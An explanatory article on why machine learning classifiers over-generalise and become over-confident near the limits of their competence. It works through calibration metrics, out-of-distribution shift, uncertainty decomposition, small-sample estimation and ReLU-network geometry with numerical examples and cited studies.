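# Over-generalisation and over-confidence in machine learning systems near the limits of their competence

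## What confidence and competence mean for a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It tends to be reliable on inputs that resemble those examples and less reliable on others. Its competence is the set of inputs or tasks on which its error rate is acceptably low. Near the limits of that set, models often over-generalise, applying a learned rule to cases where it does not hold. They also tend to be over-confident, meaning that the probabilities they attach to their answers are higher, on average, than the share of answers that are right. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical reason to study the subject, which is that people who monitor a deployed system need to know when to trust it and when to override it, and may defer to it too much if they cannot tell.

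Suppose engineers train a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs and then show it an aeroplane. It can only answer "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give this hypothetical example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They say the classifier may misclassify the aeroplane with confidence if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Say it returns "cat" with a probability of 98%.

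In that output, the classifier has over-generalised by applying a rule for telling cats from dogs to an object that is neither. The probability is also too high. A single error at 98% proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong one time in fifty at that level, but a hundred aeroplanes all labelled "cat" at 98% would show clear over-confidence. The two faults can occur separately. A classifier that labels an aeroplane "cat" at 51% has misapplied its rule just as badly, but with hardly any confidence.

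Another fault, the failure to revise, shows only when more evidence comes in. Suppose a larger system stores the 98%, and a second sensor then gives a reading that is a thousand times more likely if the object is not a cat than if it is. The probability before the reading (the prior) is equivalent to odds of 49 to 1 for "cat". The reading changes these odds to 49 to 1,000, so the probability afterwards (the posterior) should be about 5%. A system that still holds 90% shows evidence discounting, which means changing a belief by less than the evidence warrants. An image classifier on its own cannot make this mistake, because it scores each picture separately and keeps no belief to revise.

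### The training distribution and departures from it

The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training data was drawn, together with how often each kind of input occurs. For the cat-dog classifier, it includes which animals appear, how often, in what light and through which cameras. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes the two main ways that sources can differ. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y | x), the link from input x to correct answer y, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes absent from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes and gives a driving example for each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no such category. Night-time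 is a covariate shift because the categories are familiar, though performance may drop. An input can show both shifts at once. Under concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input comes to need a different answer. Confusingly, some papers use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes.

Papers define "OOD" differently too. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still one of the known labels. Li and colleagues include covariate shift in OOD. A detection score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

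Researchers also distinguish between near and far OOD inputs. For a cat-dog classifier, a fox is near and a page of handwritten digits is far. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), made the distinction by type of shift. Near sets had only new classes, while far sets also had an obvious change of style. Zhang and colleagues kept a grouping by content for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found no clear way to group the test sets by meaning for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed and labelled the harder ones "near".

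Semantic shift has a consequence that follows from the arithmetic of classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a logit of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 55.6, or 98%. Logits of 104 and 100 give the same result, because only the difference between them matters. The probabilities of the classes in the training data must sum to one, so no probability is left for "neither". With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 50%. The classifier's accuracy on a set of aeroplane images is therefore zero, and its average confidence is at least 50%, whatever it has learned. With K classes the minimum is 1/K, so the confidence of a classifier with a thousand classes could in principle fall close to 0.1%, low enough to indicate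 that it cannot identify the image.

### Noise in the world and lack of data

A probability of 50% can also be appropriate, for two different reasons. The best possible forecaster of a fair coin can give only 50% for heads. Someone who knows no Swahili can give only 50% that "kichwa" means "head" and not "tail", but a dictionary would give the answer. Both examples come from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). Uncertainty from noise in the world is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

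The usual formula for separating them starts from a collection of models that are all plausible given the training data. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(Y; Θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The last term, the epistemic part, is the mutual information between the answer Y and the choice of model Θ, which measures how far the models disagree. Suppose two models are equally plausible and both give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog". The total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog", the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. Someone who sees only the averaged 50% cannot tell which case applies.

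Not everyone accepts the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the definitions, describes a case in which only two plausible models remain and they contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is extreme in this case if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible, because the data have eliminated all but two. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the division itself contains contradictions.

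The boundary also depends on which features describe the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one feature but separate cleanly once it has a second. Similarly, a classifier that receives only an animal's weight can't tell whether a five-kilogram animal is a cat or a small dog, and this ambiguity looks like noise. Most of it disappears if the classifier also receives a photograph.

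A more serious difficulty concerns the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Inputs are 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip independent of J. At input 1, the label equals J. The training examples give no information about J, so the uncertainty about the label at input 1 stays at one bit however large the training set grows. This uncertainty is not noise either, because a single example at input 1 would remove it completely.

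Young's construction is a proof about an artificial case and does not measure how often real training sets look like this. But the cat-dog classifier has the same structure, because more photographs of cats and dogs carry no information about what to do with aeroplanes. Rare examples help only if the sample is large enough to include them. If one training example in a thousand came from input 1, a sample of 100 would miss that input about 90% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time.

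Labels are also noisy because people disagree about them. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested whether a model's low confidence marks the examples on which people disagree, using 29 models and three datasets for text classification. Measures derived from the models correlated with disagreement among annotators, but the correlations were rather low and the relationships were neither linear nor monotonic.

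### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is the probability that a system gives that its answer is right, whether the figure comes from softmax or from a sentence such as "I am 80% sure". Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

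so that of 100 answers at 80%, about 80 should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the number of answers in all. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

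Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a score s puts a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The positive cases may be right answers, or OOD inputs when the task is to detect them. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The name stands for the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. That area equals the probability in the formula.

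Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It is 90% confident in 100 of them, of which 70 are right, and 60% confident in the other 100, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and zero for the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the first group averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The second group averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which makes the overall score 0.245. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30.8% of pairs, and the two tie in 49.5%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is about 0.555, only slightly better than guessing.

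The same 200 answers, with 130 right, can carry other confidence figures:

| Confidence given | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one hundred, 60% for the other | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 70% for one hundred, 60% for the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 99% for each right answer, 98% for each wrong one | 0.34 | 0.336 | 1 |

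A model that always reports its average accuracy, 65%, as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It even gets a better Brier score than the original model. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a similar example with ten pictures, seven of them cats, where a classifier that answers "cat" with 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. The model in the last row of the table has the opposite problem. Its confidence is badly inflated, yet a threshold between 98% and 99% would catch every error. Abstention, in which a system declines to answer or passes the case to someone else, depends on ranking right answers above wrong ones, which a low ECE does not guarantee.

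The Brier score depends on both properties. The original model's 0.245 is made up of 0.2275, the score for always predicting the average, minus 0.0025 for the slight separation between the two groups, plus 0.02 for miscalibration. The total alone does not show how much each part contributes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the related point that a calibrated model can still score far from the best possible.

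One weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. In an example from Pavlovic, nine answers give an ECE of 0.104 with five bins and about 0.18 with ten. The ten-bin figure becomes 0.24 if the one answer on the edge of a bin goes into the upper bin instead of the lower. Larger test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it, because many models' answers fall mostly in the top few bins. A small difference in ECE between two models therefore deserves little weight unless their ranking stays the same when the bins change.

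Over-confidence gained wide attention when Guo and colleagues applied these measures to image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared a five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, even though the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

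### Where competence ends

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a model's "domain of competence" as the set of inputs it can handle. The answer to a single input is either right or wrong, so an error rate applies only to a group of inputs. The limits of the domain therefore depend on how someone groups the inputs and what error rate they will accept. One error in twenty may be tolerable in software that sorts holiday photographs but not in software that reads medical scans.

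The limit of a model's competence is not the same as the edge of its training distribution. Models make mistakes within that distribution. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two ImageNet test images that a network misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other as "stone wall" with a probability of 88%. A model can also succeed on inputs outside the distribution, as when a classifier trained on sharp photographs recognises a dog in a blurry one.

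Departure from the training data also comes in degrees. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) built a scale for each kind of shift. For covariate shift, it used images with increasingly severe corruption. For new classes, it divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups at growing distances in meaning from the classes of CIFAR-10. These scales produced a spectrum of difficulty for OOD detection. Under a strict definition from Zhang and colleagues, a distribution is OOD only if practically all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none. This definition covers photographs of cars in a test of an animal classifier, but not a second hospital whose patients are on average ten years older than those in the training data, although a model's error rate may well change there.

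Calibration figures depend on the population for a similar reason. The probability in Guo and colleagues' definition is an average over a particular joint distribution of inputs and answers, so the same model can get a different result on a different distribution. If Pavlovic's classifier were used at an animal shelter where three pictures in ten show cats, it would still answer "cat" with 70% confidence but would be right 30% of the time, and its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.40.

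A subtler change in the data can also make a classifier over-confident. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence on all cats, but is right on 95% of long-haired cats and 65% of short-haired ones. In an equal mix it is right 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. If the next batch contains only short-haired cats, it is over-confident by 15 points, even though the correct answer for each picture has not changed. Even in the equal mix, the 80% figure was of little use to the owner of any one cat. Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise the same concern about medical tests, where a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, not on average.

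Methods for correcting a model's confidence have the same restriction. Guo and colleagues prefer temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number fitted on held-out data. They assume that the held-out data and the later test inputs come from the same distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data.

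## How a small sample produces extreme probabilities

A classifier's measured accuracy can be badly misleading when it is based on only a few examples. Suppose a classifier labels three pictures from a new animal shelter and gets all three right. Standard calculations give very different estimates of its accuracy on that shelter's pictures.

Maximum likelihood picks the success rate θ that makes the observed results most probable. The probability of three successes in a row is θ³, which is largest at θ = 1. The estimate is therefore 100%, as it would be after a single success.

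Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the eighteenth century, starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After three successes, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to θ³, and the probability of a fourth success is the average rate under those weights:

P(fourth success) = ∫ θ · θ³ dθ / ∫ θ³ dθ = (1/5) / (1/4) = 80%

For s successes in n trials, the same calculation gives (s + 1) / (n + 2), as if the record contained one extra success and one extra failure.

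A confidence limit answers a different question, namely which failure rates the data leave open. With a failure rate of q, three successes in a row have a probability of (1 − q)³. By the usual 95% convention, a rate stays open as long as this probability is at least 5%:

(1 − q)³ ≥ 0.05, so q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

A classifier that fails on 63% of the shelter's pictures would still get the first three right one time in twenty. After a long run of n successes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, so 300 straight successes are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

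Maximum likelihood is over-confident on average, and not only after a perfect record. Suppose a forecaster watches three outcomes of some process, predicts that the more common one will come next, and gives its share so far as the confidence. For a fair coin the share is 100% a quarter of the time and 67% otherwise. The average confidence is therefore 75%, while the prediction is right only half of the time. The same calculation for other processes gives these figures:

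| Success rate of the process | Accuracy of the prediction | Average confidence, maximum likelihood | Average confidence, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% | 84% | 70% |
| Unknown, with all rates equally likely | 70% | 83% | 70% |

The share of successes is an unbiased estimate, since it averages out to the true rate over many samples. Picking whichever outcome is ahead introduces bias, because luck may have helped to put it there. A classifier makes the same selection when it reports the probability of its top class. Laplace's rule corrects for this exactly if its starting assumption holds, but it is still over-confident about a fair coin and slightly under-confident about the 80% process. More data reduces the bias. With a fair coin, the average confidence under maximum likelihood falls from 100% after one toss to 75% after three and 54% after 101.

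Over-confidence develops differently in human beginners. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning report six studies, four of which asked people to learn a task such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. According to an op-ed that Dunning co-wrote, reposted by Hot Air as *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), the symptoms were helpful but imperfect, and participants found out after every case whether they had been right. Participants were not over-confident at first, but after a few cases their confidence far exceeded their accuracy. Confidence then levelled off while performance slowly improved, but later confidence began to rise again. Sanchez and Dunning traced the initial surge to faulty theories that people formed from their first few cases. The other two studies compared self-rated with actual financial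 knowledge and found a similar pattern across age groups. (The Dunning-Kruger effect is a separate finding, about people of different skill.) Like a fitted model, the participants became more confident than a few examples justified. But maximum likelihood involves no theorising, and it is most over-confident at the first trial, when the participants were still cautious. The studies are therefore weak evidence about why learned models are over-confident.

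### A classifier with two training examples

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of input features into a probability. With one feature x and one weight w, the probability of class 1 is

P(class 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wx))

Training adjusts the weight to minimise the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, added up over the training examples. Minimising this loss is again maximum likelihood.

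Suppose the training set has only two examples, x = −1 in class 0 and x = +1 in class 1. By symmetry, each of them contributes the same amount, ln(1 + exp(−w)), so the loss and its slope are

L(w) = 2 ln(1 + exp(−w)) and L′(w) = −2 / (1 + exp(w))

The slope is negative for every w, so increasing the weight always lowers the loss, and no finite weight minimises it.

| Weight w | Loss | Probability of class 1 at x = +1 | Probability of class 1 at x = −1 |
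|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.627 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.254 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

As the weight grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the classifier approaches a step function. At x = 0.1, close to the midpoint between the examples, a weight of 10 gives class 1 a probability of 73%, but a weight of 100 gives it 99.995%. Two labels cannot justify such figures, because the same pair would occur 49% of the time if the true probability of class 1 were 70% at x = +1 and 30% at x = −1.

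The same thing happens with many features whenever the data are linearly separable, which means that some choice of weights puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights in small steps down the slope of the loss. Their argument begins with any set of weights w* that separates the data. A small move in the direction of w* pushes every example further onto its correct side and so lowers every term of the loss. The slope in that direction is therefore never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps must approach a slope of zero, so the weights have to grow without limit. After t steps they are

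w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ gives the direction of the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. The remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than ln t, if it grows at all.

In the two-example case, ŵ is 1. With a step size of 1, the weight is roughly ln(2t) after t steps, so confidence reaches 99.95% after 1,000 steps and 99.995% after 10,000. A real model's final confidence therefore depends partly on when training stops.

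Data are often separable when there are few examples compared with features. If no example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, a linear classifier can fit any labels, including random ones. A thousand CIFAR-10 pictures, each described by 3,072 pixel values, normally meet this condition.

The direction of the weights determines which class is predicted, and their length determines how confident the classifier is, so further training can improve the labels while making the probabilities worse. Soudry and colleagues showed this by training a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on large weights. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the error rate on held-out pictures fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the average log loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. If nearly all of the final loss came from the wrong answers, each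 contributed about 13 on average, which means the network typically gave the correct class a probability of around two in a million. They argue that the rise in loss does not mean the model is getting worse, but that is true only for someone who uses the labels and does not rely on the probabilities.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, including multiclass ones, and applies to deep networks only under restrictive conditions, such as training a single layer. The network experiment is consistent with the theorem but does not prove that the same mechanism operates throughout a deep network.

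### Over-confidence in a model of the correct form

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a small model of the right form can be over-confident even with plenty of data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics (2025)* gives the usual explanation for over-confidence, which is that models are large enough to memorise their training data, but this does not account for over-confidence in such a small model.

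They generated the labels from a logistic model and then fitted a logistic model to them, so the form was exactly right. The inputs had d features, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and there were n examples, with n much larger than d. In the limit where both numbers grow and their ratio stays fixed at a small value, the fitted model is over-confident at every probability p between 50% and 100%:

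p − P(class 1 | model gives p) ≈ C(p) × d/n, with C(p) > 0

Doubling the number of examples for a given number of features roughly halves the gap, but it never changes the sign.

Two effects produce the gap. First, the model fits some of the chance patterns in the training labels, so its logits are too far from zero. Where the fitted logit is 2, for example, the true logits scatter around a value below 2. Second, this scatter lowers the average true probability, because the logistic curve flattens as it rises above 50%. If the true logits were 1 for half of these inputs and 3 for the other half, their average would be 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. But the true probabilities would be 73% and 95%, which average 84%.

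Bai and colleagues checked the theory by simulation with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fitted model was over-confident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have ten cases in the rarer class for each predictor, or 20 examples per feature when the classes are equal in size. The model was over-confident even in the simulation with exactly this ratio. Bai and colleagues also ran logistic regression on 25,000 real pictures from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features, and again found over-confidence, although neither of the theory's assumptions, the normal distribution and the logistic form, applied.

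Classical statistics gives a different result because it keeps the number of features fixed while the number of examples grows without limit. Under that assumption, a model is about as likely to be under-confident as over-confident at a given p. Bai and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio of features to examples is closer to practice, which seems reasonable for models with hundreds of features but less so for a model with three.

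Their theorem also assumes training without regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, commonly by penalising large weights. In the two-example case, adding w²/2 to the loss moves the best weight from infinity to about 0.67 and the confidence at x = +1 to 66%. The penalty keeps the probability below 100%, as does Laplace's assumption that all rates are equally plausible, but neither comes from the data, and the figures of 66% and 80% depend on them.

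The result also does not extend to every possible model. Bai and colleagues constructed an alternative to the logistic curve that leads to under-confidence, but only for probabilities between about 50% and 51%. No curve of this kind can lead to under-confidence everywhere, because a curve that cannot rise above 1 has to flatten out somewhere.

### Network size and calibration

The view that larger networks are worse calibrated goes back to Guo and colleagues. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, the 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for the five-layer one. When they varied the depth and width of one type of network separately, ECE rose substantially as either increased, even where accuracy improved. ECE fell as they strengthened the penalty on large weights, and kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

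Guo and colleagues' explanation fits the theory of separable data. Once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test data got worse. Guo and colleagues noted that they could not claim causality, and their networks all date from 2017 or earlier.

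*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested the claim on a larger scale in 2021, with 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Within most families, the larger models had somewhat higher calibration error on ordinary ImageNet pictures, though they were more accurate. On corrupted pictures, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. Neither model size nor the amount of data used for pretraining, an initial round of training on a large general dataset, could explain the differences between families. For one model, pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images gave almost the same ECE after temperature scaling, between 0.018 and 0.019. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated, much as the theory of diverging weights would suggest.

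The 2021 study also shows how small samples distort measurements of calibration. If a bin contains few answers, their accuracy will often differ from their confidence by chance, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 70% confidence would show an average gap of 0.11 with ten answers in the bin, and 0.01 with a thousand. The distortion is smaller for more accurate models. In one model family, the choice of bins determined whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated than the others.

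More recent classifiers can be under-confident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three newer designs, which it compared with three older ones on ImageNet. One of the newer designs, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. The more accurate model was again the worse calibrated, but this time because its probabilities were too low, which the ECE alone does not show.

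These results did not carry over to medical images, where the datasets ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. As images of skin lesions became more corrupted, calibration error rose along with classification error, even for ConvNeXt, whereas on ImageNet the newer models' calibration error had fallen. Hekler and colleagues infer that the behaviour on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from network design. That is plausible, but they tested only one version of each design and did not vary the possible causes separately, so their comparison between generations of models cannot isolate the effect of model size or the number of training examples.

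Whether language models are over-confident or under-confident also depends on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that models tended to be over-confident on harder material but were consistently under-confident on two question sets where they did very well. Their stated confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task.

A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to its calibration. The 2017 networks were large, had little regularisation and were trained for a long time on a modest number of pictures, and the later studies changed several of those conditions at once.

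### Rare groups inside a large dataset

A large dataset can still contain very few examples of a particular kind. Suppose 1% of the cases in a test set belong to a rare group, on which a classifier gives 90% confidence but is right only half of the time. The contribution of this group to the ECE is at most

0.01 × |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.004

If the other 99% of cases are perfectly calibrated and fall in other bins, the classifier looks excellent, with an ECE of only 0.004. That is less than the gap between most pairs of models in the studies above.

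The group's over-confidence may not show up in the ECE at all. Suppose a test set of 10,000 cases includes 100 from the group, and the classifier gives each of them 90% confidence but gets only 50 right. Suppose it also gives 90% confidence to another 1,900 cases and gets 1,750 of those right, or about 92%. The bin then holds 2,000 cases with 1,800 right answers, which is exactly 90%, so it contributes nothing to the ECE. The classifier is under-confident by about two points on the 1,900 cases, and because there are so many of them, this cancels its 40-point over-confidence on the group.

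Models are prone to assign extreme probabilities to small groups. If a training set of 300 animals includes three hairless cats, all of them healthy, a model flexible enough to treat hairless cats separately can fit a probability of 100% for "healthy". The other 297 animals affect this estimate only if the model assumes that hairless cats resemble them. A less flexible model makes that assumption and gives hairless cats the same probability as all other cats, which may be just as wrong.

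Calibration by subgroup is a stricter requirement that brings such errors to light. It applies the definition of calibration within each group g:

P(answer is right | confidence = p, group = g) = p, for every p and every g

A model that meets this condition for every group in a population is also calibrated for the whole population, and it stays calibrated if the mix of groups changes. But a model can be calibrated for the whole population without meeting the condition for each group. The earlier classifier looked perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of long-haired and short-haired cats, but it does not meet the condition for either group.

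Checking the condition takes a lot of data. To measure an accuracy of around 80% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 250 cases from the group. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random test set needs about 25,000 cases to include that many. It is usually easier to collect extra cases from the group and report its calibration separately.

Testers also have to decide which groups to check, and the results will omit any group that nobody thought to record. One response is multicalibration, which requires calibration across a large collection of groups that may overlap, such as all cats, all old animals and all old cats. Bai and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2020 on how many examples it takes to estimate the multicalibration error. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million combinations, most of which will have few or no members in any realistic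 test set, so testers have to limit the collection to groups large enough to measure.

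## Why confidence stays high far from the training data

Over-confidence also arises where the training set has no examples, however many it has elsewhere. A cat-dog classifier has to label an aeroplane "cat" or "dog". It could give each class a probability of 50%, but the way classifiers divide up the space of possible inputs can lead it to give one class a probability as high as 98%.

### Decision boundaries and open space

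In *Fitted Learning*, Kardan and Stanley (2016) give the example of two apples weighing 0.2 and 0.25 kg and two watermelons weighing 5.25 and 7.3 kg. A classifier that puts its boundary midway between the heavier apple and the lighter watermelon labels everything over 2.75 kg a watermelon, including a 50 kg fruit, which may not exist.

The classifier's confidence is also highest where it has no data. Suppose it is a logistic regression with a weight of 1 per kilogram, so that a fruit of x kg is a watermelon with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 2.75))). The two real watermelons get probabilities of 92% and 99%, and the 50 kg fruit gets one about 3 × 10⁻²¹ below 1. Confidence here depends only on a fruit's distance from the boundary, so being far from the training examples does not lower it.

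Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), formalised the problem. They use "open space" for the regions far from any known data, and they define the open-space risk of a classifier f for one class as

R(f) = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball that contains all the examples of the class, and O is the open space, the part of S far from the examples. The risk is the share of the space labelled as the class that is open space. If S runs from 0 to 100 kg for the watermelons, and weights from 4 to 9 kg count as close to the data, the classifier labels 97.25 kg of the scale "watermelon". Of this, 92.25 kg is open space, so the risk is 95%. An upper limit of 10 kg on watermelons would reduce it to 31%.

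These figures depend on the size of S and on what counts as close, and Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as only one possible definition. The formula also measures volume, not how often inputs occur, so a greengrocer who never sees a fruit over 10 kg would make no more errors with the first rule than with the second.

The same geometry applies to image classifiers. Scheirer and colleagues consider a linear classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. Its "dog" region is half of the space, and a raccoon falls inside it because nothing in the training data limits how far the label extends. Their method adds a second plane to bound the region on the far side.

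Kardan and Stanley argue that ordinary training causes this kind of over-generalisation because it separates classes well but does not confine each class to the area around its examples. They trained networks on points from two concentric circles, one circle per class, and mapped the output over the whole plane. A classifier confined to its data would respond only in two thin rings. The conventional networks also gave a high output for the inner class in the empty middle of its circle, and the region for the outer class extended outwards without limit. A network with three hidden layers placed the border between the circles better than a network with one, but its output also stayed high far from the points.

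They then gave each class several output units that compete during training, and the class gets a high score only if its units' outputs agree. With two units per class, the training target for each is 0.5, and the score is four times the product of their outputs. Two outputs of 0.5 give a score of 1, but outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.36. On the same task, this network's response stayed close to the rings, although deeper versions sometimes filled part of the empty middle. The network could therefore separate the two classes without labelling the whole plane. However, this demonstration used only two dimensions, and images have thousands.

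Kardan and Stanley object to adding a background class for "none of these" because someone would have to generate examples of everything else, which would need far more data than the known classes. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, argues that neither a background class nor a rule for rejecting uncertain inputs is enough, because the system can be confident about an unknown input, as with the 50 kg fruit. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* instead adds a layer that estimates the probability of an unknown class from the network's internal activations, and proves that the open-space risk is bounded.

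### How a ReLU network approaches certainty

The fruit classifier has only one input and one weight. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for a large family of neural networks. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

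For any given input, each unit is either on or off. Inputs with the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and inside that region the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The logit of class k is then

zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + bₖ

where the slopes vₖ and the constant bₖ stay the same throughout the region. The number of regions is finite because the number of patterns is. Each region is also convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot come back. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number a, which traces a ray away from the origin. The ray crosses a finite number of borders and then stays in one region for good. From that point on,

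zₖ(ax) = a (vₖ · x) + bₖ

As a increases, the class with the largest value of vₖ · x ends up with a higher logit than every other class, and the gap grows in proportion to a. Because the gap grows without limit, the softmax probability of that class tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the last region, and it excludes a negligible set of directions in which classes tie. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the slopes very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it unless its output were constant.

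With two classes and a logit gap of 2a, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)). The table compares this with the same network after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fixed number, here 10. The last column shows a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an input by its closeness to training examples. Its logit gap in this illustration is 6 exp(−a²), where a is the distance from the data.

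| Scale or distance a | ReLU network | ReLU network, temperature 10 | RBF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 55% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 65% | 50.02% |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 99.9999998% | 50% |

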